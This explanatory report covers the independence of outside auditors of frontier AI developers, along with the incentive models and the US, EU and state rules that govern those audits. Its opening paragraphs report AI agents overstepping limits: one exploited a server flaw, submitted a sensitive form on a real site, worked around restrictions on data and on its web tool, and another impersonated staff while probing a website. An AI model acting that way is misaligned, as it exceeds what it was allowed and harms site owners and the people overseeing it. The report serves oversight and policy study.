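On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed less serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal, and it notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

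Outside testers have had similar trouble. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three incidents in October in which agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff during an evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs. The agents did not reach any private data.

Cutting off internet access prevents this kind of harm, but it also removes the conditions in which these problems appeared. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI used an AI model to simulate the whole environment, including the results of the agent's actions, so nothing the agent did could affect anyone. But the agent may notice signs that the environment is artificial. AISI is now building finer controls over what its test networks can reach, so that agents keep some realistic access without being able to contact strangers. It also requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default.

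### Too few auditors

Closing these gaps would take many more skilled people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. A frontier developer employs specialists in training, security, infrastructure and other fields, and an audit team would have to compete with it to hire them. Chiodo also says that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that they mainly need access to people.

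AI can do some of the reading. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic, which would take one person about 77 working years at a minute each. But people still have to decide what to search for and check what the AI finds, and the same few organisations keep getting the work. In the second half of 2026, METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, placed a team in the company's offices and agreed to spend at least eight weeks investigating the company's four break-ins. AISI also wanted METR to review an incident of its own.

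## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Only a few organisations can audit a frontier AI developer, and they have few potential clients. The developer usually chooses its auditor. Even an auditor with the skill and access to find a serious problem can therefore have reasons to play it down.

### What can bend an auditor's judgment

Several kinds of tie can threaten an auditor's independence:

- Fees: the company pays for the audit, so the auditor may not want to upset it.
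- Future work: the auditor hopes for another contract, or one of its staff hopes for a job at the company.
- Equity: the auditor, or a close relative, owns shares that would lose value after a bad report.
- Self-review: the auditor helped to design the safeguards it is now judging.
- Friendship: the auditor likes the people whose work it has to criticise, or used to work with them.
- Access: the auditor takes no money but cannot see anything without the company's permission.
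- Shared beliefs and funders: the auditor and the company's staff think about risk in the same way, perhaps because they move in the same circles or rely on the same donors.

Fees, future work and equity give an auditor a financial reason to hide bad news, so one can estimate how strong the temptation is. Friendship and shared beliefs are harder to deal with because an auditor can favour the company without realising it.

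### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor cares only about money and has found a serious flaw. Reporting it will cost the auditor business worth B on average. If the auditor hides it, there is a probability q that somebody will find out, which would cost the auditor C in fines and lost clients. Honesty pays only if

q × C > B

In an invented example, an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from a company and hopes to keep it as a client for five more years, which would bring in $10 million. An unfavorable report would cut the chance of keeping the client from 90% to 40%, so it would cost the auditor 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million on average. If getting caught hiding bad findings would cost $30 million, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of getting caught is above 5/30, or about 17%. That chance could easily be lower for an AI audit, because companies replace their models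 so often that people may never trace a problem back to an audit of an older version.

The auditor's other business with the company changes how much it could lose by giving an unfavorable report. In the table, the consulting work would also last five years, and an unfavorable report would put it at the same risk as the audit.

| Situation | Average loss from reporting the flaw | Chance of getting caught needed for honesty to pay |
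|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays the auditor | $5 million | Above 17% |
| The auditor also owns $20 million of the company's shares, which would fall by 10% | $7 million | Above 23% |
| The auditor owns no shares but also makes $4 million a year from consulting for the company | $15 million | Above 50% |
| Someone else chooses and pays the auditor | About zero | Any chance at all |

Many real auditors would report the flaw even if doing so lost them money. But a company that can choose among several auditors may well end up with the one least likely to report it.

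### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a company no longer chooses its auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with the environmental regulator. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the estimated cost of a proper one, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

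The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a typical audit and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
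4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously good result. In a summary of the research, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%.

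Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. This suggests that the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from a difference in which auditors took part.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

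The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the central pool or the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. In the formula, random assignment and fixed pay reduced B, the business an auditor would lose by telling the truth, while back-checks increased q, the chance of getting caught.

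The lesson probably applies to AI, because an AI company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, just as a textile factory can. But the reforms would be hard to copy.

First, a back-check needs something to measure again. The engineering colleges could return to the same chimney with the same equipment. A second AI evaluator could rerun a test on a saved version of a model, but much of METR's work at Anthropic consisted of judgments, such as how much of a speedup was due to AI. Two careful, honest teams could disagree about that. Most AI risks also have no legal limit, so it is often unclear what would count as a false report of compliance.

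The small number of AI evaluators is another problem for random assignment. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but a lottery among three or four AI evaluators would often give the company one it already knew.

Gujarat also had a regulator that wanted better information and could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the regulator approved the reforms being studied and had people on the study team. Better AI audits might change companies' behaviour much less if nobody is ready to act on the results.

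### Enron, credit ratings and the trouble with bounties

The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 suggests that a huge penalty is not enough by itself to keep an auditor honest. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the audit and about $27 million from other work for Enron. The scandal destroyed Andersen too. But the partners in charge of a large client may care more about keeping it than about a disaster they think unlikely.

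Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict, because the companies that issue debt usually pay to have it rated. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite found signs that this affects the ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at the same agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate about complex bundles of debt than the more business-oriented team that issued ratings, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but both results are consistent with the formula.

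Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) warn against the alternative of paying auditors a bounty for each problem they find. *Both Eyes Open* uses a game-theoretic model to examine how governments might reward private AI auditors. AI companies would probably learn to behave well when an auditor was good at catching them and cut corners when it was not. A good auditor would then find few problems and earn few bounties, so it would have little reason to invest in better tests.

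One proposal is to pay auditors by default and withhold the reward if it later turns out that they missed something they should have caught. Suppose good tests cost an auditor $1 million and the reward is $3 million. A company behaves safely if its auditor has good tests, so that auditor keeps $2 million. If the auditor is careless, the company cuts corners, and if the government discovers this half the time, the auditor gets $1.5 million on average. Investing in the tests is therefore worthwhile. If auditors were instead paid a bounty for catching problems, the auditor with good tests would catch nothing and lose $1 million.

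This resembles the second year in Gujarat, when auditors lost money if the back-checks contradicted them, and it has the same weakness for AI. If the government finds out what an auditor missed only one time in ten, for example, the careless auditor keeps $2.7 million on average and comes out ahead.

### How AI evaluators earn their money

METR takes no fees from companies. According to METR, it relies on donors including foundations such as the Packard Foundation and The Pew Charitable Trusts, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction, but it makes significant use of free access to those developers' models.

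That access is worth money, because METR would otherwise have to pay for it or run fewer tests. But losing it would probably hurt METR less than losing its place inside the companies, which it needs for much of its most important work.

Transluce, the nonprofit lab that studied how models respond to different users, has looser rules. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to take money from AI developers and their employees, even for evaluations, as long as it discloses this. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. Transluce received nothing directly from the companies and, when it last updated the policy, had not carried out any paid evaluations.

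Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, which addresses the crudest form of influence. But it would struggle if those employees stopped donating, and some of them presumably own shares in the companies it studies. Readers can use the exact percentages to take this into account, and few evaluators provide such detail.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit funded by donations, published the *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal. It launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. Fortune reported at the launch that some of the donations came from current and former employees of frontier AI companies. AVERI has been testing a way to reduce the company's control over an evaluation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the evaluator's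 test prompts. This would stop a company from preparing for the questions, although it could still decline to take part.

Accenture has the most obvious commercial conflict of interest, because Anthropic is paying it directly for its evaluation work. The two companies each plan to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but Stanciuc reports that neither exists yet.

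The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group to help companies adopt its Claude models and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use them (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, according to Stanciuc. If Accenture's evaluators found a new Claude model unsafe, the finding could hurt a product that their colleagues advise clients to use. In the formula, B would include the consulting income as well as the evaluation fees.

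Anthropic presents this experience as an advantage because Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. Accenture also has revenue of about $70 billion a year and could survive losing any one client. But employees whose jobs depend on the partnership might be less willing to risk losing it. The arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own statement in October that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they are evaluating.

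Desai (2026), who runs the commercial assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord requires outside assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai also warns about firms that judge controls they helped to design, and wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review.

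Schellman sells the kind of accredited assurance that Desai recommends, so stricter rules on qualifications could bring it business and keep out competitors, but the gap in the accord is real. Firms like Schellman have long experience with conflict-of-interest rules, which young AI nonprofits are still working out. However, Desai accepts that assurance professionals are not automatically qualified to assess how a model behaves.

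### Friends, former colleagues and shared beliefs

An evaluator who refuses a company's money can still grow close to its staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician quoted by Krywko, describes auditors who get a badge and a desk and start going to staff drinks on Fridays. Soon, he says, the staff are almost their friends, and criticism becomes difficult. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

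Keeping auditors out of the building would make it harder for them to talk to staff, which they need to do. An embedded evaluator can hear over lunch that a test was dropped, but may then feel awkward about reporting the person who mentioned it.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants are another precedent. In both cases the inspectors work for a public authority that the company cannot dismiss. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of their employees. An accountant who had lived with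 or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and SE Gyges thinks the same standard might disqualify METR.

Some of the criticism concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wants companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He found that many members had grown with funding from the movement, and that people moved between the members' boards and staff, and between evaluators and AI companies. For example, the head of one member organisation used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

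An auditor's beliefs about AI risk could bias an audit in either direction. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might exaggerate the evidence, or might go easy on the company that seems to take the danger most seriously. Shared beliefs can also affect what evaluators think is worth checking. Evaluators worried mainly about losing control of AI might have little interest in whether a model flatters users or a hiring tool is biased, and recruiting more people from the same circles would not fix that.

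*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hacking incident, which involved OpenAI's agents, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials argue that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluating its models.

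They have a point about expertise, since few people could learn how frontier models are trained without working with the people who train them. METR has published criticism of the company, including its view that Anthropic's evidence did not support one of Anthropic's conclusions. This shows that an evaluator with close ties can be critical, but it is weaker evidence that the ties have no effect, because outsiders cannot see which criticisms METR considered and left out. In both of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk was low.

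The Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps. By his reading, its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He adds that it does little about friends and relatives, and nothing about an evaluator's hope of getting access again.

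His invented example combines several of these. A man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation, which then receives funding from the charity of one of the company's investors. During an evaluation, his sister offers him a job at the company for four times his salary. The example is exaggerated, but parts of it resemble real events. For instance, a member of METR's team turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague check that person's work. Such a check is a sensible precaution that evaluators could make a general rule.

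### Which remedy fits which threat

People have proposed many ways to protect auditors' independence, but each deals with only some of the threats.

| Remedy | Threats it mainly reduces | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Fees | The company may still choose a lenient auditor |
| Assignment by a third party | Hope of future work | Friendships and shared beliefs in a small field |
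| Rotation | Friendship, long reliance on one client | The next auditor may want the work just as much |
| Ban on consulting for audited companies | Self-review, the largest sums at stake | The audit fee itself |
| Disclosure | None directly, though readers can allow for the tie | The tie |
| Legal protection for uninvited researchers | Reliance on permission to test or publish | No view inside the company |
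| A board that inspects auditors | Financial threats, by making concealment riskier | Inspectors may come from the same circles |

Some remedies work only in combination. Duflo and colleagues explain that back-checks would be a weak deterrent if companies still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would keep winning auditors work. Paying auditors more would achieve little without back-checks, since a plant could still bribe them. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to cover a proper audit.

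The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a system similar to Gujarat's for the United States. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign auditors to them. The auditors would be private, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act as independent experts.

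The clearinghouse would deal with both fees and future work, which pooled funding alone would not. However, the fee scheme would be opt-in, so a company that expected a bad audit could stay out unless customers, insurers or the law gave it a strong reason to join. The clearinghouse would also become a target for lobbying, since anyone who controlled it could influence every audit.

Rotation alone has a poor record. Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common. A firm that had to leave one plant could use its reputation for leniency to win work at another. After Enron, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation may make more sense for embedded evaluators because it limits the time they have to become friends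 with the company's staff, but each new team has to spend months learning how the company works.

Congress has restricted the consulting that auditors can do for the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would force Accenture to choose between evaluating Anthropic and building a business around its models. That would be a loss if few other firms could provide enough evaluators, but a strict rule would be easier to enforce than a promise to keep the two parts of the firm separate.

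Disclosure is easy, and Transluce and METR show that evaluators can start disclosing their funding without waiting for a law. But disclosure can also make people less cautious than they should be. Readers who learn that an evaluator gets a third of its money from a company's employees do not know how much to discount its findings, and the evaluator still needs that money.

Uninvited researchers have no contract to lose, but they risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats if their tests break the company's terms of use. A safe harbour would protect them from both if they test in good faith and report dangerous flaws responsibly. It would not give them more access, so their work is best used as a check on the official auditors.

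A board that inspects auditors could do what the back-checks did in Gujarat. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of listed US companies under a nonprofit board that decides who can carry out audits, investigates auditors and fines them. In the earlier example, getting caught would cost an auditor $30 million and telling the truth would cost $5 million. If inspections raised the chance of getting caught from 5% to 20%, the expected cost of hiding a flaw would rise from $1.5 million to $6 million, which is more than the cost of telling the truth. A board for AI auditors would need to see the same secret evidence as the auditors, and would have to recruit people who could understand it but weren't the auditors' friends.

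Most of these reforms would do little for an evaluator like METR, which receives no fee but could lose its access. A right of access that companies could not withdraw would probably do more for evaluators' independence than any change in funding, but under the voluntary arrangements each company still decides whom to let in.

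## What laws and voluntary agreements require

Illinois has passed the first American law that will require frontier developers to undergo outside safety audits, but the audits do not start until 2028. Meanwhile, six companies have a voluntary agreement with the White House, and other governments are trying different approaches.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Outside check |
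|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six signatories | Assessment of the company's own controls |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Yearly audit |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | AI auditors and a state agency | None, but auditors must register |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law | A state commission | None, only a study of licensing |
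| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Signatories with the most capable models | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft | Nobody yet | Audit by a licensed organisation |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Law, in force since 2023 | Employers that use certain hiring software | Yearly bias audit |

### The White House accord

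President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI, and xAI is now part of SpaceX.) Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It asks each company for four layers of control:

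1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking that nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

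This is close to the three lines model of internal audit, with an outsider added. The weak point is the standard the outsider applies. Under the accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the outsider must assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a company plans to review 1% of what its AI agents do, and reviews exactly 1%, it could get a clean report while nobody looks at the other 99%.

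The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. This fits a pattern that Cofone (2026) describes in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, in which AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems.

The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

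The auditor may be hired a month before any minimum standards exist to audit against. It could help the company write them, but would then be judging its own work.

The December meeting did not resolve Desai's complaint that the accord does not define a qualified auditor, independence or a conflict of interest. Under the four layers, the auditor's report goes to the board committee, and nobody is required to publish it or show it to the government. A company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment but no fine. At the signing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

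The administration also wants to test models itself. An executive order in June asked companies to submit their most powerful models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and told agencies to develop benchmarks for cyberattack abilities (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The White House agreed a framework with the leading companies in August but kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Government testers can see things that private auditors cannot, such as classified information about threats. But if the rules stay secret, customers cannot tell what a tested model has passed.

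### The first audit mandate

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York already had similar transparency laws, but those only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and do not require an audit.

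Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Illinois rules. A company must be audited if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

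From 2028 these companies must also have a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, protect unreleased models and respond to incidents. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful supervision, or a model that escapes control. This definition does not cover a chatbot that flatters people.

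Lawyers disagree about how much of this the auditor must check. Latham & Watkins describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act, while DLA Piper (2026), quoting the law, describes one that covers only the section on frameworks. Under the narrower reading, which the quoted wording seems to favour, an auditor would have no duty to check whether a company had reported incidents on time.

Even a narrow audit could be useful. The Illinois bill requires a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so the auditor can compare what the company does with what it promised. But the company sets its own risk thresholds, and an auditor who finds them too lax may have no legal basis for calling that a violation.

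The rules on who may audit are stricter than anything in the accord. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company still picks the auditor. The ban on financial interests would clearly stop an auditor from owning the company's shares, but it is less clear whether it would cover a consulting partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic.

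The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor and the company could still disagree over whether a right to materials allows the auditor to interview staff or test a model.

The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls, recommend improvements, name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain the method. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy. The company must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years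 afterward. As METR's assessment of Anthropic showed, much will depend on what Illinois accepts as an "appropriate" redaction.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial. The published report may put more pressure on them than the fine, because customers, investors and journalists can read that they broke their own safety rules.

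The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*), but frontier AI has no such standards yet.

### Registering and licensing auditors

California has started with auditors rather than developers. Under SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", several American bills' term for outside AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes both measures and lists them among this year's new laws. The coalition is an advocacy group whose staff testified at hearings on the California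 measures.

Neither measure requires developers to hire an auditor. A register shows the state who is doing audits and lets officials remove bad auditors if the rules allow it. Being registered will be little evidence of competence until the working groups have finished. The ban could also cause problems if California defines an audit broadly, because an academic might then have to register before testing a public chatbot without the company's permission.

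Virginia's HB 797 only directs the legislature's technology commission to study how the state could license such organisations and to recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027. For now, HB 797 puts no duty on developers or auditors.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act already requires companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, gives these companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

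Under that chapter, qualified independent evaluators must test a model for systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. They need expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and good information security. A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is if the company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

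The second exception makes sense given the shortage of evaluators, but a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could advertise terms that no good evaluator would accept. The Commission would have to check how the company searched as well as whether it found anyone.

After release, signatories are supposed to give enough outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including those with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find, which provides part of the safe harbour that uninvited researchers want. The companies report in detail to the Commission's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary.

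A company that doesn't follow the code commits no offence by that alone, but it has to show that it complies with the AI Act some other way. From August 2026, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 500 times the highest penalty in Illinois.

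The code mostly requires evaluation, however, not a full audit. An outside evaluator could follow it by testing what a model can do, without checking whether the company keeps its safety promises. The EU's yearly audits under the Digital Services Act do cover compliance, but they apply to online platforms and search engines.

### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed an audit requirement. The most detailed proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

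Under the draft, licensed verification organisations would carry out each "audit and assessment". The audit would check whether a developer has complied with the law, much as in Illinois. The assessment would also judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, so a company could no longer pass by keeping weak promises. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would analyse the reports, so one body could compare companies.

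The definition of "adequate" would be hard to apply. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, weighing each by its likelihood and size. Suppose a company expects a model to bring benefits worth $20 billion, and the worst accident would cost $500 billion. If the chance of that accident is 1%, the expected loss is $5 billion and the safeguards are adequate. At 5%, the expected loss is $25 billion and they are not. No auditor can reliably tell 1% from 5% for a kind of accident that has never happened, and the company would probably supply the forecast of the benefits.

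The federal draft also defines incidents more broadly. In Illinois, losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury, though a model that deceives its developer can qualify in some circumstances. Anthropic's four break-ins injured nobody, so they might not have counted. The federal draft covers any loss of control and a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures.

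One section of the draft deals with the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development, so a federal law could replace the Illinois audit before it starts. Even if the Illinois law stays in place, a developer can comply with it by following federal rules instead, if the state agency has designated them as substantially equivalent. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it has no reporting rules or penalties.

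### What happened in New York City

New York City already requires audits of AI hiring software. Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment about whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer or agency must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023.

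The audit compares groups' selection rates using an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 only requires the employer to publish the ratio. It sets no minimum and does not require the employer to stop using the tool, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

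Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

The study could not show that the other 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such software at all. Others may have used it but decided that it did not "substantially assist" their decisions, because a recruiter also looked at the applications. The law let employers make that judgment themselves without telling anyone. As a result, outsiders cannot tell an employer with nothing to report from one that is hiding something. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

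The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have investigated, but it relied mainly on complaints. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller's office, found that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. That is not surprising, since job applicants rarely know what software has rejected them. When the comptroller's auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, staff sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

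A fine of up to $1,500 for each day of violation would add up quickly, but only if the city detected the violation. An employer with a bad impact ratio could reasonably think that publishing it is riskier than publishing nothing, because a rejected applicant might use the figure in court.

Illinois has avoided the worst of this. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue are much harder to dispute than "substantially assist", and they cover only a few well-known companies, so a missing audit report would be obvious. But a published report can still be poor, and the attorney general's office will need staff who can judge its quality.

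### Whether rules should wait for standards

Many critics of audit mandates accept that outside checks are useful but think the field is not ready. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes AI assessment as an open technical and policy problem. Tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are hard to build, and people disagree about which risks matter most. If a law requires audits anyway, companies may pay for weak ones and advertise the results.

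Qualified auditors are also scarce, and Latham & Watkins expect the Illinois requirements to shrink the pool further, at least at first.

Auditors have a reason to want rules first. If, hypothetically, a careful audit cost $2 million, a superficial one cost $200,000, and both satisfied the accord, the careful firm would struggle to find clients. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible market protects good auditors from being undercut by bad ones. The auditor has a personal interest in this argument, but it is still right. Desai adds that very expensive assurance could shut out smaller developers and leave gaps in the market, so requirements should match the risk.

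However, waiting may not produce the standards. Few firms will train frontier AI auditors for clients who might never come, and auditors learn what a good standard looks like partly by doing audits. While governments wait, companies keep writing the standards themselves. The market has made some progress without a mandate. For example, the American accountants' association and AIUC now offer a standard examination of a company's security controls together with AIUC's certification of AI agents. But this is for business customers who want to know whether a product is safe to buy, and it does not cover what a frontier developer does with its unreleased models.

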